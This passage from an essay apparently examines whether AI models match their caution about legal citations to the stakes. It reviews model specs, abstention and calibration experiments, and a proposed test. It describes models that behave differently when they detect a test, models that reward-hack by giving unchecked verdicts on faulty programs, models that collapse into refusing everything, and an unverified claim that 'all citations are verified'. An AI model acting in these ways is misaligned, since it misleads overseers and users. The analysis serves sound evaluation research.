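Another objection is that the standard should not depend on who might adopt the text, because invented sources are unacceptable everywhere and a student revising for an exam deserves real cases as much as a judge does.

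This is surely right about a model that presents a source without good reason to think it exists. But a model can't always tell when it is inventing something. A rule against citing non-existent cases doesn't specify how sure the model has to be that a case exists, and only a model that never cites anything can be certain of following it. Other errors involve matters of degree, such as how well a case supports a claim or how much later decisions have weakened it. A thorough search for later decisions could take hours, and few people would want to pay for one before reading a private note.

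A single standard has practical advantages. The model doesn't have to guess where a text will go, users gain nothing by lying about it, and developers can test one rule more easily than many. It also covers texts that end up somewhere unexpected, like the article about *Twigg*. The main disadvantage is the cost of checking things that don't matter much, which shrinks as checks become cheaper. If the lookup in the invented example cost $0.50 instead of $2, it would be worth doing for the private note as well.

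The best policy is probably to set a high minimum standard of care for all documents and require extra work on those that an authority may adopt. If the model has the tools, it would always check that a source exists before citing it. For a proposed order, it would also read the cited opinion, look for later decisions and search for legal authority that supports the other side.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

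Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document about how they want their models to behave. Both documents contain principles relevant to this question, but applying them to court filings takes some interpretation.

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude sets high standards of honesty and discusses how Claude should weigh competing values, according to the company's summary, *Claude's new constitution*. A passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* states that Claude's position and influence differ from any human's in ways that make honesty "even more crucial". It adds that as AIs become more capable and influential, people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them about the world. Mowshowitz lists calibration as one part of the constitution's standard of honesty.

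This reasoning fits the problem of adopted errors quite well, because a false statement does more damage when many people rely on its source. But it applies to everything Claude tells anyone, so it supports a high general standard at least as much as it supports extra care for courts. Extra care also shouldn't change the confidence a model reports. If a model is 95% sure of a citation, calibration requires it to report 95% in both a private note and a proposed order. The stakes should affect what it does next, such as whether it looks up the case.

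The 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains, minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Care includes following relevant professional norms and doing work that people can rely on.

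KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article, describes a new section on context in OpenAI's Model Spec. The model should consider whether information suits a document's audience, and it should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or an action is costly. In one of OpenAI's examples, an AI agent that automatically pays bills asks the user before paying one whose bank details have changed.

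These principles seem to favour more care with a proposed order. A judge's signature is a foreseeable consequence of drafting one, since proposed orders are written to be signed, and verifying citations is a professional norm among lawyers. But this is an interpretation. A lawyer and a judge both act between the model's draft and the signed order, so OpenAI might not count the signed order as a consequence of the model's own action. The guidance on audiences also seems to be mostly about privacy. In KIberblick's example, a user who once told the model about her pregnancy later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues, and the draft must not reveal the pregnancy.

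Respect for human agency limits how far a model may go in protecting people from their own choices. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model which "privately decides" what someone really wants would undermine that person's agency. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but the user decides. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from earlier in 2026, similarly describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal and not one for its models to pursue autonomously. For a legal brief, this suggests that the model should tell the lawyer which cases it hasn't read, rather than refuse to write the brief because the lawyer might not read them. That is close to Demir's view that the user should choose the level of caution.

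Another rule may be relevant when users describe a real filing as an exercise. Under the Spec, a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. A model that extended this rule to its writing would check the citations in a supposed practice motion. However, the rule seems aimed at agents that take actions such as deleting files or sending payments. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI now lets users override the broader principle about controlling side effects.

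An earlier update, from August 2026, is relevant to people who start from a mistaken idea of the law. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

The five values can conflict. A lawyer may want a finished draft by five o'clock, but honesty requires the model to mention a case it couldn't open, and the other side would benefit if the draft left that case out. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He also contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Rules are easier to test, but a model with good general habits might do better in a situation that no rule covers.

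Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* warns that Claude might not always live up to it, and promises that the company will be open about the differences, for example in the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI also admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" its Model Spec, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

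## Whether models respond to the cost of a wrong answer

Only experiments show whether models behave the way OpenAI and Anthropic say they want them to. The simplest experiment is to tell a model the penalty for a wrong answer, raise the penalty, and count how often the model abstains.

Researchers state the penalty for a wrong answer in two ways. Some give the model a points scheme, such as 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −9 for a wrong one, from which the model must calculate the confidence threshold for answering (here 90%). Others state the threshold directly. Under such a points scheme, a model that scores below 0 would have done better to abstain on every question.

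### Frontier models and a rising threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt so that tests stop rewarding guesses. In a case study, they tried this on four of the most capable models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), using the 4,326 short factual questions of the SimpleQA test. They told each model in the prompt to abstain if its probability of being correct was below a threshold, and they gave partial credit for abstaining (0.75 of a point at a threshold of 75%).

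In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), all four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. The paper lists their scores on a scale where abstaining earns 0 and a right answer earns 1.

| Model | 75% threshold (a wrong answer costs 3) | 90% threshold (a wrong answer costs 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |
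| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |

Every score is negative, so each model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. At the 90% threshold, this means that fewer than 90% of the answers each model gave were right. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score at the 75% threshold and the lowest at 90%. That could happen if it was able to answer more questions correctly than the others but its standard for answering rose less between the two thresholds.

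### Penalties that barely register

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found even less response to the penalty for a wrong answer. They tested ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, with their RiskEval framework. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost up to 100 points. The questions ranged from school arithmetic to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard expert questions.

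At a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models almost never abstained, even on HLE. Their reported confidence correctly stayed the same when the penalty changed. Telling them to use this confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Up to a penalty of 5, the models' decisions mostly agreed with their reported confidence. From a penalty of 10, agreement dropped sharply on the harder tests. Wang and colleagues describe this as a shift into unstable behaviour, but the models' behaviour may not have changed. The confidence threshold for answering is 83% at a penalty of 5 and 91% at a penalty of 10. Some models' reported confidence falls between the two, such as Gemini 3 Flash's average of 89% on HLE. A model that always reports about 89% confidence and always answers will look consistent at a penalty of 5 and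 inconsistent at a penalty of 10.

The researchers also made the decision for the models by comparing each reported confidence with the threshold afterwards. On HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5 mini's score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. All ten models improved but still scored below 0. Wang and colleagues conclude that models may detect that they could be wrong but fail to act on it. This seems to be only part of the problem, because the reported confidence on HLE was also badly inflated. For GPT-4.1 mini, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 84 percentage points.

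In *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 mini responded just as little to penalties. The experiment used PopQA, a set of short questions, many about obscure people and works. The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, so the model should answer only if it is more than 70% confident. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 moves that threshold above 99%. But the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong stayed about the same, at 41.8% with the small penalty and 42.5% with the large one.

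Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 points did reduce the share of wrong answers, to 28.5%. A right answer earned only 1 point, so a model maximising its score would have abstained every time. GPT-5 mini became more cautious, but it still answered 68% of the questions it was able to get right.

### Where the decision goes wrong

To follow a points scheme, a model has to find an answer, estimate how likely it is to be right, and work out whether answering is worth the risk. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) investigated which of these steps fails. It tested six 2024 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on multiple-choice questions.

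In the most extreme condition, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so a model could only lose by answering. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the models refused 6% to 42% of the questions. When the researchers offered the same odds as a plain gamble with four choices and no science question, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. The models could evaluate a bet, but mostly failed to do so when they also had a question to answer.

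Giving each of the three steps its own prompt raised GPT-4o's score on GPQA from −3.21 to −0.05, with 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one. A perfect score is 1, and refusing every question scores 0. Listing the same steps in a single prompt didn't help (−3.29). Two models trained to reason at length before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also did better with separate prompts but still scored below 0.

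Separate prompts lowered scores when the penalty for a wrong answer was small. With 8 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, even a random guess gains points on average, but the models still refused some questions. Their average GPQA score was 0.36, compared with 0.41 when they weren't told about points or refusing. Wu and colleagues suggest not giving models the option to refuse in such cases.

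Models do tend to abstain when they are less confident, though. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice ones and first made the models answer all of them. They calculated GPT-4o's confidence in each answer from the probabilities it gave to the options, then adjusted these confidence scores to match how often it was right. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a false warning that some questions might have no correct answer. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, mainly those on which it had been less confident. It was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%, although the prompt had not mentioned a threshold.

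To test whether low confidence causes abstention or is only correlated with it, the researchers changed the confidence of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguished high from low confidence, and added or subtracted it while the model processed new questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of the questions when they lowered its confidence by the largest amount they tried, and on 7.0% when they raised it.

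This can be reconciled with Wang and colleagues' finding that decisions had little to do with confidence once penalties were high, if models have a habitual cut-off. A model with such a cut-off declines the questions it is least sure of, whatever the penalty. A cut-off of 77% would be needlessly strict for brainstorming and far too lax for a proposed order.

Giving a model an explicit confidence threshold can change when it abstains, though not very accurately. Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain below a stated confidence, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was much too cautious. Even when it was 80% confident, it was as likely to abstain as to answer once the threshold reached about 46%. At a threshold of 10% it abstained on 47% of the questions, as Moon notes, even though a random guess among four options is right 25% of the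 time. The accuracy of the remaining answers rose by only about one percentage point for every ten points added to the threshold.

The prompt's wording also mattered. Gemma hardly abstained under GPT-4o's prompt until the threshold was very high, so the researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the most effective one. They left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it had abstained on only 4% of the questions when first given the option. The results therefore describe models that would abstain, under prompts that led them to do so.

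### What happens when the prompt names abstention

A prompt that states a threshold usually also tells the model that it may abstain, so a rise in abstention could be due to the threshold or the permission. Moon designed an experiment to separate the two effects.

The main results come from four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3). Moon tested each model at three stages of its training after pretraining, which gave 12 versions. The test used 500 short questions from PopQA and a trivia collection, with the rule in Kalai and colleagues' wording and the threshold at 50%, 75% or 90%. Half of the prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

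| Average abstention rate | No rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. It had a large effect even when the prompt contained no scoring rule. A stricter threshold should also raise abstention, but going from 50% to 90% lowered it by only 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

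Other changes in wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. Two paraphrases of the same 75% rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. Inviting the model to say "I don't know", with no threshold, produced a rate of 55%.

The extra line both mentions abstention and restricts what the model may write, and the experiment can't fully separate these effects. Mentioning abstention probably matters more, since abstention fell to 9% when Moon only asked for a reply of a few words.

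Counting abstentions is also not straightforward, because without the extra line many models hedged or evaded a question instead of declining it. Moon used another AI model to sort the replies, and in a random sample its decisions matched hand-checked labels 97% of the time. A simpler program that looked for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence missed nearly all the abstentions from three of the four model families.

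### Abstaining often and following a threshold

The 91% alone doesn't show that these models were following a strict rule. Suppose a model is 95% sure of its answers to 20 questions, 80% sure of 30 others and 40% sure of the last 50. It should abstain on 50 questions if the threshold is 50% or 75%, and on 80 if it is 90%. If it abstains on 80 every time, it will appear to follow the rule at 90% but withhold 30 useful answers at the lower thresholds. It could also abstain on the right number of questions but choose the wrong ones.

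Moon therefore recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change with the threshold, and which questions it answers.

One way to test the decisions is to look for reversals. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50% should also decline it at 90%, unless its confidence has changed. Without the extra line, the small models were inconsistent in this way on an average of 13.5% of the questions, and the released version of OLMo 3 was inconsistent on 40.1%.

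A model that already abstains on 93% of questions can't abstain much more, which is one reasonable defence of the small models. But abstention also failed to rise without the extra line, when there was plenty of room. Four other open models abstained on 38% to 66% of the questions with the line, and the higher threshold added at most 3.4 points.

The other defence is that abstaining at every threshold would be correct if the models expected to get nearly everything wrong, but they had enough information to do better. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was true, adjusted the probabilities to match its actual accuracy, and let a separate program apply the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the program released 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. With the extra line, the models themselves answered only 7% of the questions, and 82% of those were right. Moon made the adjustment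 using the correct answers to the same questions, so it would probably work less well on new ones.

Poor self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation either, because the models did badly even when Moon gave them the probability. If the prompt said that a candidate answer had an 80% chance of being correct, for example, the model should have given it at a threshold of 75% and withheld it at 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. The average rose to 0.18 when Moon removed the question and left only the numbers. Wu and colleagues' models also reasoned better about a gamble on its own. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 seem to have given their own estimate of whether the answer was correct about as much weight as the probability in the prompt, so the test is less conclusive for them.

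Neither a good score nor a high abstention rate proves that a model is following the threshold. OLMo 2 32B, a larger model, scored 0.33 at the 75% threshold, where always abstaining would have scored 0. But it abstained on 40% of the questions at the 50% threshold, 36% at 75% and 37% at 90%, so its usual level of caution happened to suit the 75% test.

### Would frontier models do better?

Moon's results may not carry over to the models most lawyers and consultants use. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose. On a similar set of questions, none of the four released small models that Moon tested abstained detectably more at a 90% threshold than at 75%. Small models also answer fewer questions correctly. When Moon made them answer every question, they were right on 35% to 61%, depending on the model, which left fewer well-founded answers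 for a threshold to select.

Larger models seem to do better at part of the task. In three model families, the larger version responded more to a probability given in the prompt. For Qwen3, the score on Moon's scale was 0.15 with 8 billion parameters and 0.46 with 14 billion. But when the 14-billion-parameter model judged its own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention rate by only 3.4 percentage points. A model can apparently learn to compare two numbers in a prompt well before it applies that comparison to its own knowledge.

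The results for stronger models also conflict, probably because both the models and the prompts differed. Kalai and colleagues tested the developers' leading models, stated the threshold outright and gave credit for abstaining. Wang and colleagues tested mostly cheaper models, gave no credit for abstaining, and left the models to work out the threshold from the penalty, an extra step that Wu and colleagues' models tended to skip. To find out how much each difference matters, someone would have to run the same prompts on the same models.

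The results also seem to conflict on the reward for abstaining. Changing it had a large effect on GPT-5 mini, but the models Moon tested didn't respond when it rose from 0.5 to 0.9 under Kalai and colleagues' rule, which sets the reward equal to the threshold. Moon suggests that whether abstaining earns anything matters more than how much it earns. This fits both results, although the reward also changed far more for GPT-5 mini, from 0.4 to 40.

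Someone drafting a brief would probably do better to ask the model to leave a marked gap wherever it is unsure of a citation, and probably won't gain much by writing "98% sure" instead of "80% sure" in the prompt. The effect of even a plain request to admit uncertainty is hard to predict. When Zong and colleagues told three models to say "I don't know" when uncertain, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions and GPT-5 mini answered 29%, while the small model Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%, too few to be useful.

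### When nobody states the cost

All of these experiments use questions with one correct answer, usually short factual ones, and nearly all state the penalty or the threshold as a number. A user who asks for a proposed order doesn't mention a penalty, so the model has to recognise that a judge may sign the text and has to estimate how much harm a false citation could do. It then has to decide on each citation separately while writing an argument.

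Wu and colleagues point out that real risks are often described in words. For example, a patient's other illnesses can make a wrong treatment much more dangerous. They leave open how models respond to such descriptions. Zong and colleagues do not study long answers containing several claims, which they leave to future work.

Models will probably do worse at drafting than at these tests, because inferring how much harm a wrong answer would do adds a step to a task whose existing steps they already struggle to combine. A model drafting a brief also has no obvious place to abstain, since readers expect a citation after each legal claim. If small models rarely abstained until a prompt named the option, a drafting model may rarely leave a gap unless someone asks for one.

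However, models may understand a phrase like "for the judge's signature" better than an artificial points scheme. Zong and colleagues found slight evidence for this when they added five general principles to GPT-5 mini's prompt, including "Be responsible for your words and their consequences". The share of wrong answers fell from 42% to 36%, while multiplying the penalty by 100 hadn't reduced it. This result suggests that words can make a model more careful in general. It doesn't show whether a model would be more careful for a judge than for a student, because the principles were the same for every question and the experiment didn't vary who would use the answers.

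These experiments also limited the models to answering or declining. In Kumaran and colleagues' threshold test, abstaining supposedly meant asking an all-knowing model for help, but the exchange ended once the model abstained. A model drafting a brief can often look up a case instead. An experiment that counts only abstentions can't show whether a model looks things up more often when the stakes are higher.

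## How training and testing could produce fitting caution

Models may respond so weakly to the consequences of a wrong answer because most tests used during their development score a wrong answer the same as "I don't know".

### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues compare these tests to an exam without negative marking, where a guess can never score worse than a blank. They imagine a Model A that abstains whenever it is unsure, and an otherwise identical Model B that always guesses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing, and that Model B gets 8 of the other 40 right by guessing. Model B wins by 68 to 60, although it made 32 errors and Model A made none. If the test deducts a point for each error, Model A wins by 60 to 36. Any penalty above a quarter of a point per error would put Model A ahead.

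Something similar happened with two OpenAI models. Kalai and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5 mini on SimpleQA. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5 mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

Their remedy is to state the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an *open rubric*. A cautious model can then guess when errors carry no penalty, and GPT-5 mini overtook o4-mini under that rule.

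An open rubric can also change which improvements a developer keeps. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four, but it cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. With a stated penalty of one point per error, the same method raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55. Of ten influential tests they reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, so developers have little reason to adopt such a method.

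### Training a separate model for each penalty

Developers can also apply the penalty during training. In *reinforcement learning*, a program scores the model's replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. They trained a separate model for each size of penalty.

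On logic puzzles, a small model trained without a penalty for wrong answers got about 15% wrong and almost never abstained. Models trained with penalties of 1 to 5 points got less than 2% wrong. They abstained on 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones, so they had learned something about which puzzles they could solve. On competition mathematics, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut another model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but it then abstained on about a third of the problems.

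Training with a penalty of 20 failed because the model learned to abstain on everything. The model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles early in training, but then recovered and abstained on only about 10% of them. Moon cites a paper by Che and colleagues that also reports a collapse into constant abstention.

A likely explanation comes from Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*. Suppose "I don't know" always earns b, a right answer earns r, and the model's answers are right with probability p. Answering then earns more than abstaining, on average, only if

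p × r / b > 1

If the ratio is well below 1, training makes the model answer less often, so it gets little practice at answering well. If the ratio is only slightly below 1, the model may improve fast enough to avoid collapse, which is the race in the paper's title. In the paper's test on grade-school mathematics, the model began with about 70% of its answers right, so it was at risk if the reward for abstaining was more than 0.7 times the reward for a right answer. No training run that started with the ratio above 1 ended in collapse, either in this test or in the paper's tests on logic and computer code.

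They suggest rewarding attempts generously at first and cutting the reward once the model has improved. This worked on one of their logic tasks, though they didn't try it on abstention. For legal citations, the equivalent would be to start with a small penalty for a wrong citation and increase the penalty as the model gets better at finding the right ones.

A law firm could practically use separate models trained with different penalties, which might mean a cautious one for proposed orders and a bolder one for brainstorming. But repeated asking can easily weaken a model's caution. When Mohamadi and colleagues asked a model trained with a penalty of 1 the same puzzle again each time it abstained, up to 64 times in all, its right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. The remainder, mostly wrong answers, grew from 3% to 7%. That may be a good trade-off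 for puzzles, but a lawyer who clicks "try again" until a citation appears is making the same trade-off, probably without knowing it.

### Training one model to follow any threshold

A single model that adjusts to whatever threshold the user states would be more convenient. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one by varying the penalty and including it in the prompt. The model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate models.

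Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, had even less success. They drew a random threshold t for each training question and set the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t), which makes t the right confidence cut-off for answering. The trained model did not adjust to the threshold, and it abstained too often even when the prompt specified no penalty for errors.

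*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced this failure to a step in the training method, GRPO. GRPO has the model write several replies to one question, compares each reply's reward with the group's average, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose four replies are wrong and four abstain, and an abstention scores 0. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so each wrong reply is 0.5 below the average. At 90%, it loses 9 points, so each wrong reply is 4.5 below. The standard deviations are also 0.5 and 4.5, so the division gives −1 in both cases and removes the difference in penalty. Groups that also contain right answers keep some of that difference, but they were rare.

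He and colleagues therefore left out the division. Without it, a few questions with high thresholds can dominate the training, because the penalty for a wrong answer reaches 99 points at a threshold of 99%. To prevent this, they multiplied all the rewards for a question by (1 − t)ᵇ and raised b gradually from 0 to 1. At b = 1, a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong answer loses t, and abstaining earns 0, so every penalty is below 1. The multiplication doesn't change how confident a model must be for answering to be worthwhile.

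The resulting 4-billion-parameter model followed the threshold. Averaged over eight tests, it abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 10% and 49% at 90%, and the share of its answers that were correct rose from about 68% to 81%. He and colleagues describe it as the first single model successfully trained to do this.

The gradual change in the rewards seems to matter. When they kept b at 1 throughout, the model no longer distinguished between thresholds. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used those same rewards from the start on a 14-billion-parameter model, with similarly weak results. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of trivia questions the model answered by 2.0 percentage points. The share fell by 2.2 points in a comparison model that saw the same prompts but always trained with the penalty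 for 75%, so varying the penalty apparently added nothing. Terven and colleagues point out that if every reply in a group is an answer, changing t shifts all their rewards by the same amount, and the comparison with the average cancels out the shift. They also trained on only 504 questions per run, against 30,000 for He and colleagues.

### Thresholds that the model never saw in training

A model could memorise what to do at a few thresholds without understanding the rule, so it needs to be tested on thresholds left out of training. The researchers trained on thresholds up to 90% and tested up to 95% on competition mathematics. Abstention kept rising and accuracy kept improving beyond 90%. This is encouraging, but training had covered almost every whole percentage below 90%, so 95% was only slightly outside the training range. The proposed order in the invented example discussed earlier needed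 98%, which is higher than any threshold tested.

Moon left larger gaps between the trained thresholds and got worse results. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on trivia questions, with examples of when to answer and when to abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at the untrained threshold of 30%, where it should have answered more. A second version, trained at four thresholds, answered less as the threshold rose. It also scored better than always abstaining at the untrained thresholds of 40% and 60%, though not at 75%. But at untrained thresholds, its decisions matched the training rule for a neighbouring trained threshold at least as well as they matched the rule for the threshold in the prompt.

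The learned caution also depended on wording, apparently because the model had learned to react to a particular phrase. At 75%, the first version answered 1% of questions, but it answered more than 93% when "Keep your reply to a few words." was added to the prompt. When the prompt described the same kind of rule as a points penalty, the model did not answer fewer questions as the penalty grew.

Missing knowledge is another obstacle. On a newer version of SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, He and colleagues' model fell short of the requested accuracy by an average of 38 percentage points, and a version with 30 billion parameters fell short by 37. A model that got every answer wrong would have fallen short by 45. Both models would have scored higher by abstaining every time. On arithmetic and school-level algebra, they met or nearly met their targets. Recalling which case begins on a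 given page is much more like SimpleQA than like algebra, so this training would probably help least with briefs written from memory.

### Setting the threshold outside the model

The alternative is to have a separate program compare the model's confidence with the threshold, as in some of the earlier experiments. Wu and colleagues switched to this after their first method failed. They trained the model to report a confidence p with each answer, and rewarded it with 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the average reward is

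2pq − p²

which is highest when p = q. A model that is right 70% of the time earns 0.49 on average by reporting 70%, and only 0.40 by reporting 100%. Honest reporting therefore pays best. After training only on mathematics, their small model was about as well calibrated on SimpleQA as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it knew far fewer of the answers.

They also trained a version to highlight doubtful steps in a solution without removing any of the text, which is close to what a lawyer needs from a draft. But the training signal was whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was right, and a legal brief has no final answer that a program can check.

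An advantage of an external threshold is that raising it can only reduce the number of answers, however the prompt's wording affects the model. The threshold is less precise if the model's confidence is coarse. He and colleagues found that a model trained to report confidence used only multiples of 10%, so no program could separate its 92% answers from its 98% ones. That model scored slightly better overall than their own model at the smaller size and slightly worse at the larger one.

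Training a second model to judge the answers also helps. In the experiment by Terven and colleagues, 30.9% of the trivia answers were released when such a judge was used, compared with 20.2% when the original model's calibrated confidence was used, and the share of released answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. But on NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google, releasing no answers would have scored better.

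Moon found the same weakness. On PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, a 75% threshold adjusted on general trivia did worse than always abstaining. On an even mix of general trivia and PopQA questions, a 75% threshold for OLMo 3 did worse than always abstaining when Moon adjusted it with 100 labelled trivia answers, but better with 200. A firm could collect 200 checked citations, but it might have to do so separately for tax law and immigration law.

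### A proposed test with four documents

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold and suggest that a test with hidden, context-specific penalties could measure whether a model recognises how serious an error would be. A test of sensitivity to downstream authority could use the same method. The design below is a proposal, and its results are invented.

The model gets a research question that could matter to a tenant, a court and a housing agency, such as whether an emailed notice to leave is valid and how often tenants miss one. It also gets a list of 20 sources it can open. Lawyers and researchers have recorded in advance what each source supports. One source is an overruled case, and another is a study whose summary overstates its findings. Opening a source uses up part of a limited budget. Without that limit, a model might open every source for every document, and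 there would be no choice to observe.

The model then writes up the research as a private note, a brief, a proposed order and an agency comment, each in a separate conversation. Every version has the same length and covers the same 20 points, because a short order could otherwise contain fewer errors than a long note just by making fewer claims.

In half the requests, the user states the purpose ("the judge will sign this"). In the other half, the model has to infer it from a case number and a blank signature line, or from an agency's docket number. Adding a student's mock order with fictional parties would show whether the model reacts to legal formatting, and adding a private note that the user calls "extremely important" would show whether it reacts to any kind of pressure. Each request also needs several paraphrases, because wording affected Moon's models so much.

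For each draft, the testers would measure:

- false claims, including real sources cited for something they don't support
- checks, counted from the log of which pages the model opened
- disclosure, meaning how many unread sources the draft or its cover note identifies, and how many of those warnings are correct
- true claims that the draft still states plainly enough to use.

Without the last measure, a model could get a perfect score by handing in a blank order.

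Finally, each draft goes to a simulated reviewer, which can look up only five of the 20 claims and starts with any that the model flagged. Any false claims that remain count as adopted. People should also review a sample of the drafts, since a busy clerk may not look up five claims every time, as the simulated reviewer does.

With 100 research questions, each condition would contain 2,000 claims. If about 15% are false and the errors are independent, a difference in error rate of a little over two percentage points between two documents would be distinguishable from chance. Errors probably cluster within drafts, so the test would need more questions, although comparing the same question across documents recovers some of the lost precision.

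### More hedging or more checking

Suppose two models write equally good private notes, but when they write a proposed order, one hedges more and the other checks more. The table shows invented averages per draft.

| | Private note (both models) | Order by the hedging model | Order by the checking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources opened | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| False claims | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Claims hedged or flagged | 0 | 12 | 4 |
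| True claims stated plainly | 17.0 | 6.8 | 15.6 |
| False claims adopted | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.38 |
| False claims adopted if someone deletes the hedges and flags | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.75 |

The hedging model spread its 12 hedges without regard to which claims were false, so they don't help the reviewer choose what to look up, and just as many errors get through, even though the model's order sounds much more careful than its note. The hedges also weaken ten true claims.

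The checking model flags the four sources it didn't open. On average, 0.6 of the remaining false claims come from these sources and 0.4 from sources it misread. The reviewer looks up all four and catches most of what is left. If someone deletes the flags, the order still has only a third as many false claims as the other model's, because most of the improvement is in the text.

The testers should report the number of errors in each document as well as the difference between the note and the order, because a large difference isn't a goal in itself. A model that opened all 20 sources for both documents would show no sensitivity to authority, but its orders would probably be the safest.

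### How the results could mislead

A model may recognise that it is being tested and check more than it would for a customer. Fictional parties and a neat list of sources don't look like a real lawyer's request, and a judge's signature line might reveal what is being tested. Testers could use papers from real disputes, with their missing pages and irrelevant attachments, and compare the results with logs of ordinary use where users have agreed to it. The requests that don't state their purpose are also harder to recognise as tests.

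If developers train a model on the test they use to measure its caution, it may learn only to look careful. Bottman and Oblomkov show how this can happen when a model is rewarded for judging computer programs. The model could call a program faulty and supply an input that makes it fail, which the grader checked, or call the program correct, which the grader accepted without checking. When the reward for the unchecked verdict was too high, the model learned to call faulty programs correct. In a similar logic task, researchers could still identify the right answer from the model's internal activity after the model had stopped giving it, so ignorance was not the cause. A sentence such as "all citations verified" is also an unchecked verdict, and a grader should give credit for it only if the log records that the model opened the sources.

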